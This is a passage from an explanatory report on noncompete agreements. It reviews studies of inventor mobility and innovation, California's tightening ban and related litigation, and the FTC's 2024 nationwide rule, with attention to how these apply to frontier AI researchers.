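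After the reform, the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers was 19.8 percent lower than it would have been if it had followed the other states. The figure excludes inventors in the car industry, whose ups and downs could have distorted the result. Mobility in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s while it kept rising elsewhere, then climbed again in the late 1990s. One of the lawyers suggested that judges had by then grown tired of noncompetes. On a scale from one to ten, he rated the ease of enforcing them at one before the reform, eight just after it, and between four and six later.

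Specialists lost the most job mobility. Marx and colleagues contrasted a programmer who knows C++, and can work in almost any industry, with a speech recognition scientist, whose likely employers are mostly competitors of the current one. They found that mobility fell more for Michigan inventors whose patents covered a narrow range of technologies, and for those whose work built mainly on their own employer's earlier patents, than for other inventors in the state.

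The best-known sceptics are Barnett and Sichelman. In *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), they argue that the widely cited studies do not establish that noncompetes reduce mobility or innovation, and they also criticise Gilson's history of Silicon Valley. The Michigan result has at least two weaknesses. California probably supplied many of the inventors in the comparison states, and its technology boom in the 1990s could have made mobility in Michigan look low by comparison, whatever Michigan's law. Marx and colleagues also counted Montana as a state that did not enforce noncompetes, although its courts came to uphold reasonable ones.

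The other weakness is tracking people through patents, because an inventor who changes jobs and never patents again does not appear to have moved. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, explain that if stricter enforcement reduces patenting, researchers will see fewer moves even if people change jobs as often as before. This is less of a concern for the study by Marx and colleagues, since Michigan's patenting stayed close to a weighted average of the other states' until about 1995. Most of the effect on mobility is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

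Later work on Michigan suggests that noncompetes also lead workers to move to other states or industries. According to *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Marx and co-authors found in 2015 that more inventors left the state after the reform. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reported that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industry than similar workers elsewhere. Those who switched earned less, presumably because their old skills were worth less in the new field.

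### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Hawaii went in the opposite direction, banning noncompetes at technology businesses from 1 July 2015. The law defined these as companies that earn most of their income from developing software or information technology. Other employers in the state could still enforce reasonable noncompetes.

Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of Hawaii's noncompete ban in *Locked In?*, using quarterly payroll records from 2013 to early 2017. They compared Hawaii's technology workers with other workers in the state and with technology workers in other states. Their preferred estimate combines the two comparisons, so a boom in Hawaii or in software alone could not produce the result. Before the ban, about 9.1 percent of Hawaii's technology workers left their employer each quarter. The ban raised that rate by about one percentage point, or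 11 percent. Pay rose by 4.2 percent for newly hired workers and by 0.7 percent on average. The smaller average rise makes sense because the ban did not apply to existing contracts and employers rarely renegotiate pay in the middle of a job.

The effect on departures is about as large as the effect in Michigan, even though the two studies used different data and examined laws that changed in opposite directions. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the Michigan effect as 15.4 percent, based on the version of that study published in 2009.

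But Hawaii is one small state, and the gains faded. The rise in new hires' pay fell from about 5.5 percent in the first year to 1.7 percent in the next three quarters. The payroll records also count everyone who left an employer, including people who were dismissed or stopped working. It is a little puzzling that departures jumped as soon as the law took effect, since most of the people leaving must have had older contracts that the ban did not cover. Perhaps many of them thought their old clauses had lapsed too, or something else happened in Hawaii's technology sector that year.

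The law also banned clauses that stop people from recruiting their former colleagues. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) points out that such clauses can restrict people in much the same way as a noncompete, because they stop founders from hiring the people they know best. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from this ban.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used records of individual workers in thirty states from 1991 to 2008 to study how the gap between technology workers and other workers in jobs held and earnings varied with the strictness of state law. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, a technology worker had held about 8 percent fewer jobs than a similar worker in a state that did not enforce noncompetes, and had earned 4.6 percent less in total. The comparison assumes that other differences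 between the states affect technology workers and everyone else alike. That is a strong assumption because the states without enforcement may include California, whose technology industry is exceptional for many reasons.

Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025) avoid that problem in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* by following changes in state law over time. They found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduces earnings and job mobility, and also harms workers across the state border. They attribute part of the fall in pay to the loss of outside options. Workers who cannot credibly threaten to leave have less bargaining power, even when employers are short of staff.

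### Patents, start-ups and training

Whether job mobility helps innovation is a separate question. A 2016 post on the law blog Written Description described an earlier paper that called the claim about mobility the "weak thesis" and the claim that mobility improves innovation the "strong thesis". The strong thesis is harder to test because companies that cannot keep their staff may spend less on research and training.

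Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei made the most thorough attempt to test the strong thesis. They used a scale that scores each state on seven legal questions, such as how courts treat an overly broad clause. These scores changed 73 times between 1991 and 2014, and about nine in ten changes came from court rulings. In a 2002 Virginia case, for example, a judge held that continued employment alone did not make a noncompete binding if the worker signed it after being hired. Such rulings arise from a dispute between one employer and one employee, so they are unlikely to be a response to the local economy.

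After a typical increase in the enforceability of noncompetes, a state's patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 16 to 18 percent compared with states whose law had not changed. The drop grew over time and lasted at least ten years. Inventors changed jobs less often and fewer new businesses started. Patenting fell most in the areas of technology where mobility fell most.

At the same time, a typical increase in noncompete enforceability raised publicly traded companies' research and development spending, relative to their assets, by about 10 percent. Yet the same companies produced fewer patents. Both sides of the old argument therefore seem partly right. Noncompetes encourage companies to invest, but on these figures the loss from slower movement of people and ideas is larger.

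Patents can fall without invention falling, because a company that can hold on to its staff may prefer to keep its discoveries secret. To check for this, Johnson and colleagues looked at drugs and medical devices, where competitors can easily copy a product and companies patent nearly everything. Patents fell there too, although that estimate was less certain. They also found almost no change in how often listed companies mentioned valuable trade secrets in their annual reports. These checks are sensible but less reassuring for software, where secrecy is a more practical alternative to patenting.

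Johnson and colleagues left California out of their main sample because its patenting grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state offered a fair comparison. They left out Washington and Vermont for a similar reason. Adding the three states back made the estimated harm larger, if anything. But most of the evidence comes from modest legal changes in other places, so it is of little direct use in estimating the effect of a complete ban in a state already full of technology companies. The estimates also vary by state. Patenting fell in ten of the fifteen states studied, and in three of the other five the change was close to zero.

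Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) reached a similar overall result in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, estimating that an average increase in noncompete enforceability reduces patenting by 13 percent. In a November 2025 revision, they reported larger effects on the most novel patents. The agreement between the two teams is encouraging, but both built their scores on the same legal scholar's work, so an error in his scale could affect both results.

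Studies disagree about whether stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduces patenting more at start-ups or at established companies. In the 2024 version of their paper, Reinmuth and Rockall found that the decline came mainly from established companies, while Johnson and colleagues found that start-ups' patents fell about twice as much as other companies' did. Studies also disagree about investment. Johnson and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Jeffers linked stricter enforcement to more spending on buildings and equipment but not on research, the reverse of their own finding. But Jeffers agreed that fewer new firms enter when noncompetes are easier to enforce, and Starr and co-authors found in 2018 that employees were less likely to leave and start companies in states that enforced them.

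The evidence on training is closer to what defenders of noncompetes would expect. Evan Starr found that employers offered significantly more training where they could enforce noncompetes, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But workers did not share in the gains, and under strong noncompetes they earned about 4 percent less per hour than workers who were free to leave. The model above has the same trade-off, in which noncompetes lead to more training but worse matches between people and firms.

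Economists have not settled how enforcing noncompetes affects productivity. Chang, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effect of Noncompete Enforceability on Productivity* that, in theory, enforcement could raise productivity by encouraging investment, or lower it by keeping people in the wrong jobs and discouraging effort. Lipsitz worked for the Federal Trade Commission when he was working on the patent study, though he and his co-authors wrote in their own names. The commission relied on research of this kind for its nationwide ban in 2024.

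### Clauses that no court would enforce

Many workers do not know the law, and a noncompete clause can deter them even when it is void, but all the studies of state law assume that the law is what matters. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, tested the effect of the clause itself in an experiment with two finance companies and about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The job was a short task reviewing the résumés of candidates for a finance position at the first company. Contracts were randomly assigned to have no noncompete, one on the seventh page, or one announced in the first message and on the first page. Every contract included a promise of confidentiality.

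Most people who received the hidden version missed the noncompete. The typical recruiter spent about two seconds on the seventh page, and a third skipped it. Those who had taken the job got an offer from the second company, a competitor, an average of about four weeks after finishing the task. The noncompete made no detectable difference to whether they accepted until the first company sent a routine reminder of their obligations. After the reminder, contracts with a prominent noncompete led to 36 percent fewer moves to the competitor than contracts without one, and contracts with a hidden noncompete led to 52 percent fewer.

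Whether a recruiter lived in a state that enforced noncompetes made no meaningful difference. Cowgill and colleagues cite earlier work by Prescott and Starr, who found that workers generally do not know that California's courts refuse to enforce noncompetes. If void clauses still keep some Californians from changing jobs, the gap in mobility between California and other states understates how much mobility would rise if nobody signed noncompetes.

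The experiment also tested the usual justification for noncompetes, that they protect confidential information. About 4 percent of the recruiters who completed the first task passed confidential résumés to the competitor, and removing the noncompete did not increase that share. This suggests that a confidentiality agreement was enough in this case. But a file of résumés is worth far less than an unpublished method for training an AI model, and freelancers doing an hour's work could not expect a signing bonus from a rival or a lawsuit. Cowgill and colleagues say that the result may not extend to other kinds of trade secrets.

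### How much carries over to AI researchers

Recent research on AI staff mostly addresses other questions. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found that AI talent shifted heavily towards the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. A separate project followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. According to Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Both projects document a move out of universities, which rarely use noncompetes, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if one laboratory could stop its staff from joining another.

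Some newer papers look at moves between companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps the moves of AI workers and examines whether a firm's place in that network helps predict its later performance. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses differences in states' noncompete laws to help isolate the effects of hiring AI workers. It treats the laws' effect on mobility as established, so it does not independently test that effect.

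An enforceable noncompete would probably restrict frontier AI researchers more than the average engineer. They are specialists, like the speech recognition scientist in the Michigan study, and nearly every employer that could make full use of their skills is a competitor. A year away from such a fast-moving field would also set them back considerably. In Britain, where reasonable noncompetes are legal, Google DeepMind has used them for some of its AI staff. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, some UK-based researchers have considered moving to California to avoid them, which resembles the departure of inventors from Michigan.

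AI researchers can afford lawyers, and a rival that wants them badly enough will pay for the legal advice, so they are much less likely than a freelance recruiter to stay in a job because of a void clause. They can also demand something in return for signing a valid noncompete. Studies of other highly paid groups support this to some extent. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with noncompetes earned more in states that enforced them strictly, and another with the same result for chief executives, although a third found that enforcement lowered executives' pay. The evidence that noncompetes reduce wages is therefore weakest for people whose incomes are closest to those of AI researchers.

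Noncompetes may also have a small effect on how often executives change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* cites a 2023 study by Shi in which executives who had signed noncompetes were about 1.8 percent less likely to leave in a given year. Executives and researchers do different work, but Shi's result is a reason not to assume that the 11 to 20 percent effects from Hawaii and Michigan apply to everyone.

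The case for job-hopping also looks different when research needs enormous computing power. In the model of the computer industry cluster, the firm with the best design only has to hire more people. An AI researcher with a good idea may also need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few employers have. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) makes the general point that keeping a researcher in place does not prove that innovation was blocked, because other firms may lack the resources for the same work. Moves between two well-equipped laboratories could still spread ideas quickly. The researchers' high pay also suggests that they keep a large share of the value they produce, as the model requires.

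People who are kept from leaving may not do their best work. Gill (2025) describes a study of companies that changed owners, in which inventors bound to the new owner by noncompetes later produced fewer patents. A state-run project that kept researchers against their will could have the same problem, although some of the inventors may have produced less because they disliked the new owner or its plans.

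Finally, the retention figures are calculated as if departures were independent and spread evenly over a large workforce. That is reasonable for thousands of engineers but not for the few thousand researchers at the frontier, who often know one another and may leave together, as the eleven Informix programmers did. Losing only 180 people in a year could still cripple a laboratory of 1,000 if they included most of the team that trains its largest model.

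## How California tightened the ban between 2008 and 2026

Because California companies could not enforce noncompetes, some tried to keep their staff by agreeing with competitors not to recruit each other's employees, writing narrower restrictions, choosing another state's law for their contracts, or charging people for leaving. Courts and legislators have since blocked most of these methods for people who work in California. The law is much less certain for people who move there with a contract from another state.

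### The no-poach agreements

In the best-known no-poach agreements, pairs of Silicon Valley companies promised not to "cold call" each other's employees (approach people who had not applied for a job). Apple and Adobe had such an agreement by May 2005, according to a complaint the Justice Department filed in September 2010. Apple had others with Google by 2006 and with Pixar by April 2007, and Google had one with Intel by September 2007. In June 2007 Google also promised not to cold call employees of Intuit, a software company.

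Senior executives managed the agreements. Apple kept an internal "Do Not Call List", Google listed the protected companies in its hiring manual, and Pixar's executives told their personnel department to keep a paper trail.

An engineer at Adobe could still apply to Apple, but Apple's recruiters would not call her, and cold calls were one of the main ways technology companies hired skilled people. A call could help even an engineer who stayed, because she would learn what she could earn elsewhere and could ask for a raise. She could hardly challenge an agreement between the companies that she had not signed and probably did not know about.

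The Justice Department objected that the agreements had no limits on place, type of job, product or time, and so were broader than any real collaboration between the companies would need. Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them for five years from making any agreement that restricted competition for employees, by cold calling or any other method. Google said that it had dropped its policy in late 2009 and that there was no evidence the policy had affected hiring or wages, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*.

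Employees sought compensation in a class action. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled early for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel in August 2014, then approved one for $415 million in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation* (2015). That settlement covered 64,466 people, who would receive about $5,770 on average.

The employees' side had estimated their losses at $3.07 billion, or about $47,500 per person, so the settlements totaled 14 percent of the claim. Antitrust law triples the damages that plaintiffs prove at trial, so the companies could in theory have owed more than $9 billion. But the companies were ready to contest the estimate, and the employees could have lost. Because the case settled, no jury decided how much the agreements had reduced pay.

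### *Edwards* and *Ixchel*

While some of these agreements were still in force, the California Supreme Court decided how far an employer could use a contract to restrict employees' work after they left. The case concerned Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. He had promised that for 18 months after leaving he would not work for any client he had served in his last 18 months there, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 142 Cal. App. 4th 603* (2006). He had also promised not to solicit the firm's clients or staff. He could still join any other accounting firm and serve other clients.

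Some federal judges, including those of the Ninth Circuit, had upheld some noncompetes as a "narrow restraint". In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected this exception, holding that section 16600 voids even a narrowly drawn noncompete unless a statutory exception applies, such as the one for people who sell a business. It also held that an employer who uses a void noncompete may have to pay damages for interfering with the employee's prospects, as Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008) explained.

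A laboratory might let its researchers join any rival but bar them from working on the rival's largest models for six months. Before 2008, a federal judge might have enforced that clause as a narrow restraint. Since *Edwards*, such a clause has been void, however short the period. By the same reasoning, most promises not to solicit customers or former colleagues may also be void. Employers can probably still stop former employees from using protected confidential information to win customers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California Supreme Court Expands Rights of Departing Employees*.

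Courts apply a more lenient test to contracts between businesses. The drug company Ixchel had a contract with another drug company, Forward. Forward then settled a dispute with Biogen, a third drug company, by agreeing to end that contract and make no new ones with Ixchel. Ixchel sued and argued that, after *Edwards*, section 16600 voided every restraint on trade, however reasonable.

In the *Ixchel* ruling of August 2020, Liu disagreed. He held that courts should apply a rule of reason to restraints on business operations and commercial dealings, which means asking whether a restraint harms competition overall. According to the law firm Pillsbury, courts already used this test under California's main antitrust statute. The decision did not overrule *Edwards*, so an employee's noncompete remains void whether or not it harms competition.

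It can be hard to tell which test applies, because a contract between two businesses does not always get the softer one. In August 2026 a California appeals court refused to enforce a noncompete against a former franchisee, someone who had paid to run a business under another company's brand. Both sides were businesses, but the court distinguished the case from *Ixchel*, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Court of Appeal Holds Post-Term Noncompete Unenforceable Under California Law*.

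### The two statutes of 2023

After *Edwards*, an employer who put a void noncompete in a contract usually risked little, and many employees did not know that it was void. In *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), the Legislature found that California employers still had their staff sign clearly void noncompetes. Even void clauses may affect workers. In the later experiment with freelance recruiters by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, noncompetes deterred people after a reminder from the employer, whether or not their state enforced them.

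SB 699 added section 16600.5, which took effect on 1 January 2024. An employer now commits a civil violation by entering into a contract that is void under the ban or by trying to enforce one. Current, former and prospective employees can sue for an injunction, actual damages or both, and if they win, the employer must pay their reasonable legal fees. The section sets no minimum award. A researcher who ignored a noncompete clause and changed jobs without trouble might recover little beyond her legal costs, but one who lost a highly paid offer could claim a large sum.

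The section also applies no matter where or when someone signed the contract, even if the job was outside California. The legislators were thinking of remote work and out-of-state employers that tried to stop California companies from hiring their former staff.

A companion law, *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023), took effect on the same day. It wrote the *Edwards* rule into section 16600, which now voids employees' noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored". The legislature described this as a statement of existing law, so employers cannot easily argue that narrow clauses in older contracts survive.

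AB 1076 also added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful to include a void noncompete in an employment contract or to require an employee to sign one. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to notify affected current employees, and affected former employees who had worked for them after 1 January 2022, that their noncompetes were void. They had to write to each person individually, at both their last known postal address and their email address. Since a reminder deterred the recruiters from moving, a letter saying the clause was void could plausibly have the opposite effect.

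A violation of section 16600.1 counts as unfair competition, for which the Attorney General and other public prosecutors can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500. If a court counted each missing letter as a separate violation, a company that failed to notify 1,000 people could owe $2.5 million.

AB 1076 may also affect no-poach agreements. Section 16600 now covers contracts that restrain someone who is not a party to them, such as an engineer whose employer and a rival have agreed not to recruit each other's staff. A bare no-poach promise between competitors was already risky under antitrust law. It would be harder to judge a case in which two laboratories build a data centre together and promise not to hire each other's engineers until they finish it. The new wording favours the engineers, but the companies could ask a court to apply the more lenient *Ixchel* test, and the outcome is uncertain.

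### Charges for leaving

By 2025 legislators thought employers had found a substitute for noncompetes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 692 (Kalra)* (2025) described contracts that required workers to pay their employer if they left before a set number of years. Supporters called these "stay-or-pay" contracts and said employers often presented the charge as the cost of training. Unions backed a ban, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's hospital association opposed it. Morgan Lewis' *California Bans Stay-or-Pay Employment Clauses* (2025) called the resulting law the most comprehensive of its kind to date.

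*Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) added section 16608, which applies to contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. Employers may not require workers to pay a debt, or start or resume collecting one, because the job has ended. Nor may they impose any penalty, fee or cost on workers for leaving. The ban covers replacement hiring costs, lost profits and the repayment of visa expenses, which could matter to laboratories that recruit abroad. Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions Require Employers to Review Repayment Agreements* (2026) interprets the definition of "worker" as including independent contractors.

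Three of the five exceptions cover government loan repayment or forgiveness programmes, approved apprenticeships, and contracts for the lease, financing or purchase of a home. A fourth lets an employer recover tuition for a degree that is useful elsewhere and not required for the job, if the contract meets several conditions.

The exception that matters most to AI researchers covers signing bonuses. The employer must put the repayment terms in a separate agreement, tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do it. The retention period may last no more than two years, and the employer must offer to pay the bonus at the end of it instead, with nothing to repay. If she takes the bonus up front, the amount she owes must shrink as she works and cannot include interest. She owes it only if she quits or is fired for misconduct.

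For example, a laboratory could pay a new researcher $1.2 million and ask her to stay for two years. If she resigned after 18 months, she would have to repay at most a quarter of the money, or $300,000. If the laboratory laid her off, she would owe nothing. A rival that wanted to hire her could easily cover the $300,000.

The exception does not seem to cover a bonus paid in advance to someone who has already worked at the laboratory for three years. The laboratory could still promise to pay her the bonus after she works two more years, or grant stock that vests over that time, because neither would require her to repay anything. AB 692 therefore restricts a company's power to take money back much more than its power to pay people to stay.

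Workers can sue for their actual damages or $5,000 each, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and an injunction. They or their representatives can also sue on behalf of others in the same position. The June 2025 version of the bill would have extended the $5,000 minimum to ordinary noncompetes, but the final version limits it to stay-or-pay terms.

Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, think the new limits may lead employers to bring more trade secret claims. However, in February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the claims of Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI, while allowing xAI to amend them. The judge found that even if an employee took code before joining OpenAI, as xAI alleged, that did not show he had used it there.

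### People who bring a noncompete to California

California courts had sometimes protected workers from other states before SB 699. In 1998, a state appeals court refused to enforce the noncompete of a computer consultant from Maryland whom a California company had recruited to work in California. Her contract named Maryland law, which allowed noncompetes, but the court applied California law. However, a California statute cannot control judges in other states, so an employer based elsewhere has good reason to sue in its home state.

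In 2024, DraftKings, a sports betting company in Massachusetts, sued a former executive, Michael Hermalyn, in federal court there to enforce a one-year noncompete governed by Massachusetts law. Hermalyn, who lived in New Jersey, had left for a California subsidiary of Fanatics, a rival, and said the new job required him to live and work in Los Angeles. He asked a California court to void the noncompete. The Massachusetts judge barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year.

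The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, upheld the order in *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024). To escape the choice-of-law clause, Hermalyn had to show that enforcement would offend a fundamental policy of California, that California had a "materially greater interest" in the dispute than Massachusetts, and that California law would have governed if the contract had named no law. He did not show that California's interest was materially greater, so the court did not decide the other two issues.

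Hermalyn relied on a 2018 case in which the highest court in Massachusetts had applied California law despite a similar clause. But the employee in that case had signed his contract in California and worked there before and after he changed jobs. Hermalyn had done none of his DraftKings work in California and had travelled to Massachusetts for it at least 25 times in two and a half years. The Massachusetts noncompete statute also played no part in the earlier case, because it covers only agreements made since October 2018. Massachusetts legislators had considered a ban like California's and settled on a compromise, so the judges in Hermalyn's case treated both states' policies as deliberate choices. They reasoned that California's interest might be greater, but that Hermalyn had not shown it was materially greater.

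Hermalyn also asked the court to leave California out of the injunction. The judges refused, partly because online sports betting is illegal there and his job was to look after customers in other states. A researcher who trains models in San Francisco could make a stronger argument for that exception, because almost all her work would take place in California. But the exception would let her do exactly what the noncompete forbids, and the First Circuit also held that California's policy could not override that of Massachusetts.

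She might do better in a federal court in the Southeast. Under an older ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, federal judges there should not bar someone from working in states that void noncompetes, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). This could matter because a Florida law of July 2025 presumes that noncompetes are enforceable if they meet its notice and income requirements. The ruling does not bind Florida's state courts.

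Federal judges in California have also read section 16600.5 narrowly. Eric Poer moved from California to Nevada in 2019 and signed a noncompete with the consulting firm FTI the following year. His contract specified that Maryland law applied. He argued that he still had access to FTI's San Francisco office and worked for Californian clients, but the Northern District of California applied Maryland law because the dispute had no real connection to California. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* describes another case, in which a judge transferred an employee's lawsuit to Tennessee, where he lived and worked, although his employer was based in California.

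Smith, Mufson and DiGennaro (2025), in *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings*, presented such decisions as a way around the law. Their firm had represented DraftKings, so they had an interest in that reading. Later rulings have been more favourable to employees.

In August 2025 the Eleventh Circuit (2025) revived a claim under section 16600.5 by Lisa Carrandi, who had signed a noncompete in Georgia. She later moved to California and worked there for the same company before joining a competitor. The judges held that her contract's choice of Georgia law covered only claims under the contract itself, and hers rested on a California statute. They left the lower court to decide which state's law governed her claim. Employers can respond by writing broader choice-of-law clauses, as Foley & Lardner's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial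 Application* advised. In January 2026 a federal court in southern California likewise let two former managers at a mortgage company pursue claims under the section, without yet ruling on whether they should win.

In June 2026, a North Carolina judge held BioSkryb, a biotechnology company in that state, liable for having tried to enforce void terms against its co-founder Jason West. BioSkryb had sued West over promises not to solicit its staff and customers. His employment agreements named California law. West countersued under section 16600.5, and the company dropped its own claims before the ruling. Damages are still to be decided. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026), the judge found enough of a connection to California in the company's board meetings and lawyers there, and in West's 25 or more work trips to the state.

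In both cases, the trips helped the judge justify applying the law that the contract named. This had hurt Hermalyn, who had travelled to Massachusetts, but it helped West, who had travelled to California. *BioSkryb* therefore shows how far section 16600.5 can reach once California law governs a contract, but it offers little help to a researcher whose contract names Massachusetts law.

People who already live and work in California have better protection. If an employer requires them, as a condition of employment, to have California disputes heard in another state or to give up the protection of California law, section 925 of the state's Labor Code lets them void that term. The rule covers contracts made, modified or extended since 2017. It does not apply to an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the choice of court or law, so a senior researcher who hires a lawyer to negotiate her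 contract could lose this protection.

Even for these employees, a strong legal position may not prevent a lawsuit in another state. Ronald Guadagno, who had always worked in California, signed an agreement there in 2024 that called for disputes to be decided under Texas law in Texas courts. After he joined a competitor, his former employer sued him in a federal court in Texas. He asked a California judge to stop the company from enforcing its restrictions. In a tentative ruling (*Ronald Guadagno v. Argano Ultimate Holdings, LLC, et al*, Santa Barbara Superior Court, 2026), the judge thought the terms were probably unenforceable, at least in part, but declined to interfere with the Texas case. Guadagno could make the same arguments in Texas, and his California lawsuit could continue.

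Moving to California is therefore most likely to free someone from an old noncompete if she had already worked there for her former employer, or if a California court decides the case first. It is least likely to help if she did all her earlier work in another state, signed the noncompete under that state's law, and her former employer sues there. A researcher who leaves a Boston laboratory for San Francisco could easily be in that position. No court has settled whether section 16600.5 protects her, and *DraftKings* suggests that a federal judge in Massachusetts would enforce a valid noncompete.

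### Which clauses are valid

The table assumes that the employee lives and works in California, except where it says otherwise.

| Clause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Noncompete that applies after the job ends, however narrow | Void, and unlawful to include in the contract |
| Noncompete given by someone who sells a business | Valid within the limits of the statutory exception |
| Promise not to work for a rival while still employed | Generally valid |
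| Promise not to solicit customers or former colleagues after leaving | Generally void; disputed where confidential information is involved |
| Confidentiality agreement | Generally valid |
| Charge for leaving, in a contract made since 2026 | Void unless one of the five exceptions applies |
| Repayment of part of a signing bonus | Valid if it meets all the conditions of AB 692 |
| Loss of unvested stock on leaving | Generally valid |
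| Another state's law or courts, as a condition of employment | Employee can void it, unless her own lawyer negotiated it |
| No-poach agreement between competitors | Unlawful if it serves no wider collaboration; otherwise disputed |
| Noncompete that someone signed while working in another state | Disputed; depends on the contract, the person's ties to each state and the court |

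## The nationwide ban of 2024 and why it failed

A researcher who moves to San Francisco with a Massachusetts noncompete could still have it enforced against them, because California's ban does not bind judges in Massachusetts. A federal ban would have applied in every state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created to prevent unfair methods of competition, adopted one on 23 April 2024 by three votes to two. It was due to take effect on 4 September, but a federal judge in Texas set it aside two weeks earlier, and the agency abandoned its appeal in 2025.

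### What the rule banned

The FTC had proposed the ban in January 2023 and received more than 26,000 public comments, over 25,000 of them in favour. The final *Non-Compete Clause Rule* (2024) barred employers from making new noncompetes with anyone who worked for them, including contractors, interns and volunteers. It would also have made most existing noncompetes unenforceable and required employers to tell the people bound by them, which they could have done by mass email, by the day the rule took effect.

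The rule made an exception for senior executives, defined as people in policy-making positions who earned at least $151,164 a year. The FTC estimated that they made up less than 0.75 percent of workers. Their existing noncompetes could stay in force, but employers could not make new ones. The FTC thought executives were less likely than other workers to suffer serious harm from a noncompete, and it acknowledged that cancelling their agreements could cause practical problems. Most frontier AI researchers earn far more than $151,164, but few make policy for a whole company. A laboratory's chief scientist might have remained bound by an existing noncompete, while most of her staff would have been free to join a competitor.

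Some commenters wanted a wider exception for highly skilled people and for anyone who knew trade secrets. The FTC refused both. It found that skilled workers below the executive level rarely got anything meaningful in return for signing, and it expected employers to argue that almost everyone knew something confidential. Traynor had raised the same difficulty in California in a 1965 remark about trade secrets.

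The definition of a noncompete also covered terms that punished people for competing. A clause requiring a worker to pay her old employer $50,000 if she joined a rival would have counted, as would a clause cancelling pay she had been promised if she did so. A confidentiality agreement would also have counted if it was so broad that she could not work in her field at all.

Employers would still have had several ways to keep employees under the rule. The FTC said that it did not cover fixed-term contracts, in which an employee agrees to stay for a stated period, because such contracts do not restrict what she does afterwards. It also did not cover notice periods during which an employee stays at home on full pay and benefits, so a Boston laboratory could have kept a researcher away from its rivals for a year by continuing to pay her in full. The laboratory could also have reclaimed a bonus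 from someone who left early, as long as the amount was no more than the bonus and did not depend on where she went next.

Some commenters also objected on national security grounds, warning that the ban would help China hire American semiconductor experts and acquire their knowledge. The FTC responded by limiting the rule to work in the United States. Where state law allowed it, an American company could still have barred its staff from joining a competitor in Beijing.

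### What the agency expected

When it announced the rule, the FTC (2024) estimated that noncompetes bound 30 million people, nearly one in five American workers. It expected the ban to raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year and to increase new business formation by 2.7 percent, or more than 8,500 additional businesses a year. It also projected an average of 17,000 to 29,000 more patents a year for ten years.

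The evidence supports the direction of these effects better than their size. The agency had to extrapolate from studies of changes in state law, and most of those changes only made noncompetes somewhat easier or harder to enforce, without banning them. The patent forecast is the least certain of the three because the evidence on innovation is the easiest to dispute.

### Employers outside the agency's reach

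The rule could apply only to employers that the FTC can regulate. The statute that created the agency excludes banks, federal credit unions, airlines and other common carriers, and some businesses covered by a 1921 meatpacking law. Nonprofit employers were also generally exempt, according to a notice distributed by Public (2024).

A federal agency that employed AI researchers directly would probably also have been exempt. The rule applied to any "person", which it defined as an individual, company or other legal entity within the FTC's jurisdiction, including anyone acting under the authority of state law. The definition did not mention people acting under federal authority, and American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. No court ruled on the question before the rule was gone, so this exemption is an inference.

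The rule would have covered a private company working for the government, because such a company is an ordinary corporation. If a government-run project had left its researchers on a commercial laboratory's payroll, the rule would have barred the laboratory from giving them new noncompetes, even if the government was its only customer. If the project had made them federal employees, the rule would probably not have protected them. It would not have prevented a fixed-term contract in either case.

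### The lawsuits of summer 2024

Ryan, a tax services company in Texas, sued the FTC on the day of the vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups joined the case. On 3 July Judge Ada Brown barred the FTC from enforcing the rule against the plaintiffs, but the order did not protect any other employer.

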